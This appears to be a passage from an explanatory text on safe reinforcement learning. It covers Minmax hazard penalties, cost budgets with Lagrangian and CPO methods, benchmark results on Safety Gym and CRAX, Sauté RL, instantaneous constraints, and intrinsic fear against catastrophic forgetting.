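The first half can be proved by contradiction. Suppose the best policy were not the safest one. From some state, switching to the safest policy would lower the chance of ending in a hazard by at least C. The switch could lose at most D × (R_max − R_min) in other reward, because in the worst case every step changes from the highest reward to the lowest. A penalty larger than this maximum loss divided by C would make the switch worthwhile, so the original policy could not have been the best.

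### Why randomness raises the penalty

In the full version of the chain, moves fail with probability p. A failed move at s0 takes the agent in the opposite direction, and a failed move at s2 leaves it where it is.

Whichever action the agent chooses at s0, it ends up either in the hazard or at s2. From s2 it needs 1/(1 − p) more steps on average, so the route through s2 takes an average of 1 + 1/(1 − p) steps in total. The hazard's reward must be lower than −(1 + 1/(1 − p)) to make the safer action better. The table compares this exact limit with the formula.

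| p | D | C | Minmax formula | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | −2.5 | −2.11 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | −4 | −2.33 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | −10 | −2.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | −12.5 | −11 |

Randomness therefore raises the penalty needed, in this case by making the path to the goal longer. It can also raise it by reducing the effect of the agent's choices. In the opening example, the careful route cuts the risk by only 5 percentage points, so the penalty has to be 20 times the reward given up. The formula accounts for this by dividing by C. In the chain, though, unreliable moves at s0 shrink the difference in reward between the two actions as much as the difference in risk, so dividing by C makes the penalty larger than necessary.

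### Two problems with the theorem

The table contradicts the second half of the theorem. At p = 0.25, a penalty of −3 is milder than the Minmax penalty of −4, yet the best policy is safe. A simpler counterexample is an agent that can step either to a goal worth +1 or into lava worth 0. Here R_min = 0, R_max = 1 and D = C = 1, so the formula gives a penalty of −1, but the agent prefers the goal without any penalty.

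A plot by Nangue Tasse and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When p is just below 0.5, a penalty that leaves out D is half the Minmax penalty, and they found that it still produced safe policies. The error is in their proof of the second half, where one line reverses the sign of R_min − R_max but not the sign of the probability difference it multiplies.

A separate problem is that the definition of C can make the formula divide by zero. In the chain, both actions do the same thing at s2, so two policies that differ only there have the same chance of a safe ending from every state, and C is 0. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this by counting only two "relevant" policies, but the definition doesn't include that restriction.

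Removing duplicate actions would not be enough, because C can be 0 without them. On a grid where moves always succeed, an agent can have a short and a long way around the lava. Both are safe, so C is again 0, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that deterministic tasks have C = 1. A simple repair is to compare only policies whose chances of a safe ending differ somewhere. C is then 1 on this grid, and the argument for the first half still works because it compares an unsafe policy with the safest one.

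In a 2024 poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that guarantees safe policies regardless of the task rewards, and no longer equate it with the formula. They use D and C only to calculate a lower and an upper bound. They also state that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly on all large problems. The later journal version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), presents the work mainly as a practical algorithm.

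### Estimating the penalty during learning

The algorithm in both versions replaces D and C with the agent's own value estimates. If every step of the longest episode gave the highest reward, the return would be D × R_max, and if every step gave the lowest, it would be D × R_min. Nangue Tasse and colleagues substitute the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated, V_max and V_min, and take C to be 1. In the 2023 version, all four quantities start at 0, and the agent repeats these steps:

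1. Take an action and observe the reward and the next state.
2. Update R_min and R_max if the reward is a new extreme, and V_min and V_max if the estimated value of the current state is one.
3. Set the penalty to the lower of R_min and V_min − V_max.
4. If the next state is unsafe, replace the reward with this penalty.
5. Update the policy and the value estimates as usual.

The designer does not choose a penalty, but still has to specify which states are unsafe.

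The value gap can give a much better estimate of the penalty needed than the formula. In the earlier example, the goal is worth +1, each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and the safe route takes 40 steps. The agent avoids the lava if entering it gives less than −3 in total. D is at least 40 and the last step gives 0.9, so even with C = 1 the formula gives a penalty of −40 or lower. Once the agent has learned the safe route, its values range from −3 at the start to 0.9 beside the goal, so the algorithm sets the penalty at −3.9.

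V_max never falls below 0, so the penalty is always at least as bad as the lowest value the agent has estimated. If moves always succeed and the estimates are accurate, then in any state, entering a hazard can't be better than continuing safely. Random moves remove this guarantee because the reduction in risk may be small.

The penalty offers little protection early in training because it starts near 0, so the first contacts with lava barely reduce the agent's reward. Even after the penalty grows, the Q-table entry for a move into lava still reflects the old, smaller penalty until the agent makes that move again.

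Random contact with the hazard makes the penalty grow, because each contact lowers the value of nearby states, which can lower V_min and so enlarge the next penalty. Suppose the worst state leads straight into the hazard with probability q whatever the agent does, and ignore all other rewards after that state. The penalty then settles at −V_max/(1 − q). With V_max = 1, this is −2 for q = 0.5 and −10 for q = 0.9. If contact is certain, as for a robot moving too fast to brake, the penalty grows without limit. It cannot shrink, because the algorithm keeps the most extreme values, including any wrong early estimates from a neural network.

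### The Lava Gridworld

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a small grid with one lava cell, a wall and a goal. The agent received +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step. The environment replaced the agent's action with a random one with probability 0.25, called the *slip probability*. They used Q-learning with ε = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, and averaged the results over 70 runs. The paper's text gives 10,000 episodes per run, but the learning curves extend to 100,000.

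They compared the learned penalty with fixed penalties between 0 and −5. Small fixed penalties led to policies that entered the lava and ended episodes early, while large ones made learning slower. The learned penalty balanced failures and learning time well. The plot's step counts are rescaled, so it shows the direction of the trade-off but not how much extra training a large penalty requires.

In a second test, they varied the slip probability between 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The agent learned larger penalties when slips were more likely, all roughly between −1 and −3. Its failure rate still rose with the slip probability, because it started next to the lava and could not always avoid slipping in.

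### The Safety Gym comparison

The main test used PointGoal1-Hard, where a collision gives −1 and ends the episode. Nangue Tasse and colleagues added their penalty to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. They compared this version, TRPO-Minmax, with plain TRPO and two methods designed to keep cost under a limit, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. They trained each method ten times for more than eight million steps, with a cost budget of 0.

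| Method | Failure rate | Return |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | High | High |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | High | High |
| CPO | High | High |
| TRPO-Minmax | Much lower | Lower |

Nangue Tasse and colleagues published these results as curves, without exact figures. The three baselines had short episodes, which suggests they collected reward quickly and then crashed. Among them, TRPO had the most collisions in total and CPO the fewest. TRPO-Minmax still learned to reach goals, but it stayed well away from hazards and so earned less of the reward for moving towards the goal.

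The comparison does not show that *estimating* the penalty helped. TRPO kept the original collision reward of −1, which is small compared with the plotted returns of around 10. TRPO with a fixed penalty of −10 or −20 might have done just as well, but the comparison did not include that version in this environment.

They also repeated the test with a cost budget of 25, the value Ray and colleagues used for the original task. This budget has no effect in PointGoal1-Hard, because the first collision ends the episode and so an episode's cost can never exceed 1.

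Another experiment used the original PointGoal1 task, where the robot can enter a hazard and continue. TRPO-Minmax received its penalty at every step inside a hazard. It had fewer violations than the baselines but struggled to earn reward. The penalty is too large for this kind of hazard because its size reflects everything the agent could lose if the episode ended. The penalty also accumulates, so a robot that spends ten steps in a hazard receives it ten times.

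In a simpler environment with one large pillar between the robot and the goal, TRPO-Minmax had similar failure rates and returns when the probability of a random move was 0, 0.25 or 0.5, with five runs at each setting. A single obstacle leaves the robot plenty of room to stay clear, so the result may not carry over to crowded spaces.

### Ranking several bad outcomes

The Minmax penalty treats every hazard as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggested weighting it by the kind of harm, but did not test this. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) ranks kinds of harm for agents that combine previously learned tasks, such as "reach a sphere" and "avoid purple objects".

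Larger penalties come from repeatedly multiplying the ordinary step penalty by a *penalty multiplier*, C_p, which is unrelated to controllability. If moves always succeed, C_p is the number of extra steps the agent may take to avoid an unwanted region. The table uses a step penalty of −0.1 and C_p = 20.

| Event | Multiple of the step penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 1 | −0.1 |
| Passing through an unwanted region | C_p | −2 |
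| Passing through a forbidden region | C_p² | −40 |
| Ending at the chosen region when it does not satisfy the task | C_p² | −40 |
| Ending anywhere other than the chosen region | C_p³ | −800 |

Suppose a three-step route through one unwanted region has a total reward of −2.2. A clean route of 15 steps has a total of −1.5, so the agent takes it. If the clean route took 25 steps, its total would be −2.5 and the agent would go through the unwanted region.

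To guarantee the ranking, C_p must be at least the length of the longest route the agent could need. For each pair of regions, Leahy and colleagues find the shortest route among those that cross the fewest unwanted regions, then take the longest of these routes. With C_p at least this large, even the longest such route that avoids unwanted regions is penalized no more than crossing one unwanted region. This length can be much smaller than the diameter D because it excludes needlessly long routes.

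The penalties still grow quickly. With C_p = 100, the penalty for the worst outcome is 100,000, a million times the penalty for one step. Leahy and colleagues found that the penalties made it harder for agents to learn, partly because rewards were very negative early in exploration. They note that a smaller multiplier often works in practice, though the guarantee no longer applies.

Their other solution was to add the penalties only after the agent could reach its goals. This makes learning easier, but the agent has no reason to avoid unwanted regions until then, so it is a poor choice where harm during training matters. Leahy and colleagues selected the best policies from four random seeds to demonstrate their method and did not measure how much harm the agents did while learning.

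### Exploring with and without a penalty

A small penalty does not necessarily discourage exploration. In *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments*, Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to map a 50-by-50 grid with 45 round obstacles. At each step the robot could move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. If the chosen move would cause a collision, a safety filter substituted the closest safe move.

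They designed four reward functions and trained one policy with each, adding a penalty of −1 for every move the filter had to replace. They then trained four more policies without that penalty. The simplest reward function gave +100 for mapping 98% of the area. The second added +1 for each newly discovered cell. The third also gave −0.5 when a step revealed nothing new. The fourth usually replaced this −0.5 with a reward for moving closer to large unexplored areas.

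They tested the eight policies in 100 random environments. The policies trained with the penalty generally needed the filter less often. The robot explored fastest with the fourth reward function and the penalty, typically mapping 95% of the area in about 605 steps and over 99% in 1,000.

With only the +100 reward and no penalty, the robot typically mapped 6.7% after 1,000 steps. Adding the penalty widened exploration, but results varied greatly between environments and typical coverage stayed below 60%. A robot that rarely reaches 98% coverage receives almost no reward to learn from, so the penalty may have helped because the robot could learn from it which moves were blocked. The robot could also have avoided the penalty by standing still, and a reward for new cells gives it a reason to move.

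Calzolari and colleagues tested only one size of penalty, which was small compared with the reward for discovering several cells in a single step. The filter blocked collisions with or without the penalty, so the study measures how often the robot attempted unsafe moves, not how often it collided. The team trained one policy per reward function, so some of the differences may also come from chance in training.

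## How are hazards that recur handled with cost budgets?

A designer who doesn't know how large to make a penalty can instead decide how much harm is acceptable. This is often easier when a hazard recurs, because a single contact does limited damage and the attempt continues. The designer sets this limit as a cost budget, and the learning algorithm has to find the policy that earns the most reward within it.

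### A limit on expected cost

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), on which Sun and colleagues based their early-termination method. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the task for a single cost as

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, d is the budget, and J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ] is the expected discounted cost. Benchmarks usually report the undiscounted cost of an episode, and the difference matters. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted total of only about 2.5.

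Suppose a robot passes the same fork ten times in an episode because its goal keeps reappearing on the other side of a room. The shortcut leads through a danger zone for five steps, at a cost of 1 per step, and earns 0.4 more reward than the detour. Always taking the shortcut costs 50 per episode. With a budget of 25 and no discounting, the robot does best by taking the shortcut half the time, which earns 2 more reward per episode than always taking the detour.

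No fixed penalty reliably produces this behaviour. The robot always takes the shortcut if each unit of cost subtracts less than 0.08 from the reward, and never takes it if each unit subtracts more. At exactly 0.08, the two routes are equally good, so the penalty doesn't favour any particular mixture of them.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The *Lagrangian method* treats the size of the penalty as something to learn. It replaces the constrained task with

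max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The *multiplier* λ is the penalty per unit of cost. For a policy that exceeds the budget, the minimum is minus infinity, because λ can grow without limit. For a policy within the budget, the best λ is 0 or makes no difference, and only the return counts. In practice, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its average cost.
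2. Improve the policy using reward minus λ times cost.
3. Change the multiplier to max{0, λ + η × (average cost − d)}, where η is a small step size.

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.001 and the robot at the fork adapts fully to each new λ. At first it takes every shortcut and exceeds the budget by 25, so λ rises by 0.025. After four rounds, λ is 0.1 and the robot takes only detours. Its cost is now 0, so λ falls to 0.075 and the robot returns to the shortcuts. From then on, its cost alternates between 50 and 0. The average over time is exactly the budget of 25, but half of these policies exceed it, and whether the final policy does depends on when training stops.

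Real agents change more gradually, which smooths the swings but does not remove the early excess. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate its constraint while the multiplier is still adapting. A variant called PID Lagrangian is designed to damp the swings by also adjusting the multiplier based on the current excess and how fast the cost is changing.

### Constrained policy optimisation

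Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) checks the budget at each change of the policy. In the simplified form given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it chooses a change Δθ in the policy's parameters that solves

maximise g·Δθ subject to J_C + b·Δθ ≤ d and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ

Here g and b estimate how the return and the cost respond to small changes in the parameters. The last condition keeps the new policy within a *trust region* around the old one, where these estimates are reasonably accurate. H measures how strongly a change in the parameters affects the choice of actions. In the fork example, an agent that started with detours would take the shortcut more and more often until its estimated average cost reached 25.

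Achiam and colleagues prove that after an exact update, the cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then following the old one. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 × ε. If ε is 0.1, that is 140, while a cost of at most 1 per step can never have a discounted total above 100. The guarantee is then empty, so whether CPO keeps to the budget is a question for experiments.

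The practical version of CPO also relies on approximations and sampled data. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) points out that the resulting errors force CPO to take extra steps to recover from violations, and that these steps do not always work.

### How well the methods keep to the budget

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019 with CPO and Lagrangian versions of standard algorithms as baselines. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes Safety Gym as one of the most popular public benchmarks in the field. Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji and colleagues, has more robots and tasks. It includes danger zones, pillars, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. In the Push task, the robot pushes a box to a goal that moves after each success, as in the Goal task. The usual budget of 25 allows the robot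 to be in a danger zone for 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison using *CRAX*, a faster benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method for 500 million steps with ten random seeds and a cost budget of 25. The table shows, for each method, how many of the 24 combinations of task and level ended with a final policy whose average cost was below the budget. It also shows in how many of those the method earned the most reward among the methods that stayed below the budget.

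| Method | Treatment of cost | Within budget | Best of those within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed rate | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts a multiplier with damping | 19 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty when the policy exceeds the budget | 17 | 8 |
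| FOCOPS | Limits cost within a trust region | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 14 | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget most often but rarely earned the highest reward. The ranking by reward depends partly on settings unrelated to safety. On Point Push, lowering PPO's limit on the size of each update from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. The comparison did not include CPO.

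Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the budget during training on the easiest level. They recorded the excess in average cost at each point, counting it as 0 when the policy was within budget, and averaged these values over all of training. P3O learned fastest overall but had the largest excess on every task except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, its average excess was larger than the budget itself, which the final scores don't show because all four methods met the limit by the end of training. PPO-PID exceeded the budget by less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either went over, as expected from its damping.

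The Lagrangian method did worse in other studies. *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a competing method, shows training curves in which the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO stayed above the limit on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, while CPO stayed close to it or above it. The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. Eckel and colleagues trained on Safety-Gymnasium for 10 million steps, a fiftieth of the *CRAX* runs, and none of their five methods met the budget of 25 in the Goal task. Even if the multiplier eventually settles at the right value, that does little to help when the agent's early contacts with hazards cause real harm.

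When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost budgets of 15, 25 and 35, cutting the budget from 25 to 15 lowered the reward much more than raising the budget from 25 to 35 increased it.

### One long stay or many short ones

A robot that stays in a danger zone for 25 consecutive steps has the same total cost as one that touches it 25 separate times. Eckel and colleagues distinguish the two cases with a measure called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). In a 1,000-step episode, the long stay scores 0.025 and the separate touches score 0.001. They calculated EMCC for each third of training, averaging only the worst 10% of batches.

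The table gives their results for the Safety-Gymnasium Goal task. SAC (soft actor-critic) is an algorithm that reuses data from earlier policies. One version replaces the multiplier with a smooth barrier near the limit, and another, WCSAC, limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

| Method | Cost per step in training | EMCC, first third | EMCC, last third | Final cost | Final return |
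|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 27.1 | −1.6 |
| CPO | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 42.6 | −0.4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 57.1 | 25.7 |
| SAC with barrier | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 64.6 | 26.4 |
| WCSAC | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 42.0 | −5.1 |

TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian had nearly the same cost per step, but in the worst batches, the longest stays in a danger zone lasted roughly 340 steps for TRPO-Lagrangian and 110 for SAC-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian's negative return suggests that its robot sometimes got stuck in a zone, while the SAC robots drove through the zones on their way to goals.

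Eckel and colleagues conclude that the longest stays become shorter during training for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which learn only from the current policy's data, but follow no clear trend for the SAC methods. On the Goal task, however, TRPO-Lagrangian ended with longer stays than it began with. Each result averages only three seeds. On the *CRAX* tasks, the 95% confidence interval at three seeds extended about 40% of the mean in each direction, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

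An unsafe policy can also have a low EMCC. In Circle2D, a small test environment with 50-step episodes and a budget of 5, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training because it went straight through the forbidden area. It spent about nine steps there in each episode, nearly twice the budget. EMCC is therefore useful only alongside the total cost.

A designer who knows that long stays are worse can make the cost increase with the length of the stay. If the k-th consecutive step in a zone costs k, 25 separate one-step visits still cost 25 in total, but one stay of 25 steps costs 325. The agent would then need to observe how long it has been in the zone.

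### Breaches that average out

Two episodes with costs of 5 and 45 average 25, so they satisfy an expected-cost budget of 25. If we count only the amount by which each episode exceeds the budget, the total excess is 0 + 20 = 20.

Randomness alone can cause such breaches. If the robot at the fork flips a fair coin each time, its expected cost is 25, which satisfies the CMDP's constraint. But in about 38% of episodes it takes the shortcut at least six times, for a total cost of 30 or more.

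Trained agents can also spread cost unevenly across episodes. In the Goal task, CPO's final policies had an average cost of 42.6, and the worst half of their episodes averaged 85.2, so the other half must have had zero cost. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) found that TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO learned to favour performance from some starting positions and safety from others in a double-pendulum task, and met the cost limit only on average.

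*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) uses a measure called *cost regret*, which adds up the expected violations over all of training, so a cautious policy late in training can't offset a reckless one earlier. The excess measured in *CRAX* is similar. But both are calculated from each policy's expected or average cost, so the coin-flipping robot would score 0 on either. To detect its breaches, an experimenter has to calculate the excess for each episode before averaging.

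### Limits that hold at every step

A stricter rule applies to each step separately: the agent must choose an action a in state x with g(x, a) ≤ 0, where a positive g means that the action is unsafe. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, distinguish two ways to count violations of this rule:

soft violation = max{0, Σ g}, hard violation = Σ max{0, g}

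If g alternates between −1 and +1 over 100 episodes, the soft violation is 0 because the safe episodes cancel the unsafe ones, while the hard violation is 50 because it sums only the positive values. The ordinary Lagrangian update has the same weakness as the soft violation, since each safe action lowers the multiplier and offsets the increase from an earlier unsafe one.

Their algorithm chooses the action with the highest value of

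Q(x, a) − Z × max{0, ĝ(x, a)}

Both estimates are deliberately optimistic. For an action the agent has rarely tried, Q is probably too high and the estimated danger ĝ is probably too low, so the agent tries it. If the action turns out to be unsafe, ĝ rises and the penalty applies. The factor Z grows with every violation, never falls, and is at least k in episode k. The agent therefore explores aggressively at first and avoids known unsafe actions more and more strictly over time.

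The argument for accepting risk early is that an agent with no prior knowledge can't identify the safe actions without trying some unsafe ones, so it may as well learn about them quickly. Wei and colleagues prove that, for costs with a simple linear structure, total hard violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. A run 100 times as long would have about ten times as much total violation, or a tenth as much per episode. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than square-root growth on every problem of this kind.

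The algorithm was tested on a 10 by 10 version of Frozen Lake, a grid with hazards where the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9. Over 1,000 episodes, it earned about as much reward as an unconstrained algorithm, which ignored hazards, and incurred much less cost. A version with the ordinary Lagrangian update learned little and beat the unconstrained algorithm only on cost. These results support the stricter way of counting violations. They are weaker evidence for aggressive exploration, because neither comparison algorithm combined the same penalty with cautious exploration.

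An agent that starts with some knowledge may be able to avoid early violations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) assume that the agent knows a safe starting area and that safety changes gradually from place to place, so the agent can judge nearby states before entering them.

### Knowing what is left

The robot at the fork could avoid both wasting reward and exceeding its budget if it could observe how much budget remained. It would take the shortcut five times and then switch to the detour, for an extra reward of 2 and a cost of exactly 25 in every episode. A robot that observes only its position must make the same choice, or choose with the same probabilities, on all ten visits. To be certain of staying within budget, it can never take the shortcut. Once-only tokens pose the same memory problem, except that the robot has to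 track collected tokens instead of spent budget.

*Sauté RL* adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at z = d and changes by

z′ = (z − cost) / γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. Sootla and colleagues set γ_c to 1 in their experiments, so each cost is simply subtracted. While z is at least 0, the agent receives the ordinary reward. Below 0, it receives a large penalty n at every step instead. With an infinite penalty, any policy that solves this new task with a finite loss keeps every episode within the budget with probability 1. The designer can then use a standard algorithm without a multiplier.

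In practice n is finite, and its size matters, as with any fixed penalty. In the double-pendulum task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that went over budget, but values of 10,000 and above led to new overruns, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

They also removed z from the state and kept the penalty. In the double-pendulum task, the agent became too cautious, left much of its budget unused and performed much worse. In a simpler pendulum task, removing z did little harm. Every episode there started from nearly the same position, so the agent had used a similar amount of its budget by the same point in each episode and could do without z.

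With z in the state, one policy can also work with several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, though a few episodes exceeded the budget. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within the limits more reliably.

*Sauté RL* did much worse in *CRAX*, where it met the budget in only 6 of 24 cases. One possible reason is that once the budget is used up, the agent receives the same penalty n at every step whatever it does, so it has no reason to leave the danger zone and learns nothing more about the task. An untrained agent that exceeds the budget early in each episode would therefore learn little from the rest of it, much as if the episode had ended at the breach.

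Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method, *Sauté RL*, does not address violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) introduces a follow-up called Simmer, which changes the starting budget on a schedule during training to reduce these violations. In the *SteinGate* comparison, *Sauté RL* and Simmer exceeded the limit by less than the Lagrangian methods, but they still exceeded it frequently.

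### Budget or prohibition

A budget suits a recurring hazard when each contact does a small amount of harm and the harms add up, as with wear on a machine. The designer should set the limit according to who or what is harmed. If the same robot is used in every episode, limiting the average harm across episodes may be enough. If each episode affects a different patient or passenger, the limit should apply to each episode separately, because low harm to one person does not make up for high harm to another.

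A budget gives the agent no reason to avoid contacts that keep its total cost within the limit. If the shortcut at the fork earned only 0.01 more than the detour, the best policy would still take it five times and use up the whole budget of 25. A small fixed penalty alongside the budget prevents this. At 0.01 per unit of cost, each shortcut incurs a penalty of 0.05, which outweighs the extra 0.01 of reward.

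A prohibition is more appropriate when even one contact is unacceptable. Tomilin and colleagues contrast self-driving cars, which cannot be perfectly safe among unpredictable pedestrians, with controlling a nuclear reactor, where there is no margin for error. A prohibition is the same as a budget of 0, because costs are never negative and so can average 0 only if practically every episode has zero cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tested ten existing methods, including CPO and several Lagrangian ones, on Safety-Gymnasium with a budget of 0.

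The Lagrangian method is poorly suited to a budget of 0. The average cost can never be below the limit, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Every accidental contact during exploration permanently raises the penalty, and the agent may end up avoiding the task along with the hazard.

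## Why do agents return to hazards they have already been punished for?

An agent that has learned to avoid a hazard can enter it again later, even though neither the hazard nor the penalty has changed. This mainly affects agents that store their value estimates in a neural network. A Q-table has a separate entry for each move in each state, so the low value for a move into lava stays the same as long as the agent stays away. In a network, each update changes weights that also affect the estimates for other states, including states the agent no longer visits. This loss of earlier learning is usually called *catastrophic forgetting*.

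Avoiding the hazard makes the problem worse, because the agent stops collecting data about it. A DQN usually trains on a *replay buffer*, a store of recent steps that the algorithm samples at random. Suppose the buffer holds the last 100,000 steps, and the agent touches lava 500 times in its first 20,000 steps and then never again. By step 120,000, the buffer has no record of touching lava, so nothing in the training data keeps the estimated value of those moves low. If the estimate drifts above the value of the other actions, the agent enters the lava, is penalized, and has to relearn the danger.

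A larger buffer only delays this. If the buffer kept every step, the 500 contacts would make up 0.005% of the data after 10 million steps, and about one in 625 training batches of 32 steps would include one of them. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that the share shrinks towards zero whether the algorithm samples from recent steps or from all of them.

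The problem appears in a small environment called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position s between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player by 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise, and earns a reward of s. Going past either edge ends the episode. The solution is simply to move right when s is below some threshold and left when it is above. A DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it began always moving right, which takes the player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 steps. In the states the agent still visits, the reward rises with height, so a network trained on those states can easily overestimate the value of going further.

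### Catastrophes in Pong

Saunders and colleagues found the same pattern in the Atari game Pong, where they defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen. The agent learned to avoid the bottom most of the time, but the rate of catastrophes levelled off above zero. The penalty for a catastrophe was 46 points larger than the best return their agents achieved, so too small a penalty can't explain why catastrophes continued.

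To find the cause, they counted how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe while a classifier blocked the attempts. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it sampled actions at random from its policy or always took the most probable one.

| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
| Most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 |
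| Sampled | 0 | 0.003 |
| Most probable | 0 | 0 |

Attempts fell only when the learning rate was zero. Removing random action choice while learning continued made them more frequent, so randomness was not the main cause. In an agent that had mastered the game and was still learning, the probability of the catastrophic action moved between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. At 0.3, an agent that faces the choice three times has a 66% chance of making the mistake at least once.

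Saunders and colleagues say their test strongly suggests catastrophic forgetting. The test shows that continued updates lead the agent to attempt the punished actions again, but not that missing data is the only reason. Their algorithm also included a small entropy bonus, which may have contributed. Switching learning off would keep a safe policy safe, but the agent could no longer improve or adapt.

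### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that learns to recognise danger and has its own permanent memory. This *fear model*, F, gives each state a score between 0 and 1. The agent learns as usual, with three additions:

1. After a catastrophe, store the last k_r states before it in a danger buffer, and the earlier states of that episode in a safe buffer. The number k_r is the *fear radius*.
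2. After every step, train F on a sample that is half danger states, labelled 1, and half safe states, labelled 0.
3. Subtract the fear score of the next state, multiplied by a *fear factor* λ, from the Q-learning target.

With the usual discounting, the new target is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′)

If the next state is a catastrophe, the target is r − λ, where r is the reward and λ is the fear factor. The fear factor starts at 0 and grows during training, which Lipton and colleagues found more stable. The danger buffer never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. The designer only needs to be able to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened.

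Lipton and colleagues describe F as the probability of an imminent catastrophe, but training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states makes F's output much higher than that probability. Suppose a state accounts for 10 of 1,000 entries in the danger buffer and 1,000 of 1,000,000 entries in the safe buffer. About 1% of visits to that state led to a catastrophe, but a perfectly trained F would give it 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 0.91. The agent may therefore avoid places that are only slightly risky.

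The fear radius also matters. In Cart-Pole, an agent pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole. With a small radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly. In the runs with repeated failures, F reacted only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues then used a radius of 20 moves.

#### How much reward fear can cost

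The fear penalty is not potential-based shaping, so it can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a danger state with probability at most ε, then training with a perfect fear model lowers the average reward per step by at most

λε

The proof takes three steps. The fear penalty lowers the score of the original best policy by at most λε. The policy that is best with the penalty scores at least as high as the original one does under the same penalty. Removing the penalty can only raise the new policy's score.

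With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. But in Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so the bound guarantees nothing once the best policy spends 2.5% of its time in danger states. That is a real possibility because the most rewarding ground is next to the edge. Lipton and colleagues give a similar example of a robot barber, which earns more for a closer shave up to the point where it cuts the customer.

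A second theorem covers an imperfect fear model and shows that the extra loss approaches zero as the number of training examples, N, grows. The proof bounds the classifier's error by 3,200 × (V + log(1/δ))/N, where V measures how flexible the classifier is and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. For V = 1,000, the bound stays above 1 until N exceeds about 3.2 million, so it guarantees little for a neural network in practice.

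#### The results

In Adventure Seeker, all agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling off the hill within 14 episodes. They also did far better than an ordinary DQN in Cart-Pole. Lipton and colleagues then tested them on three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe.

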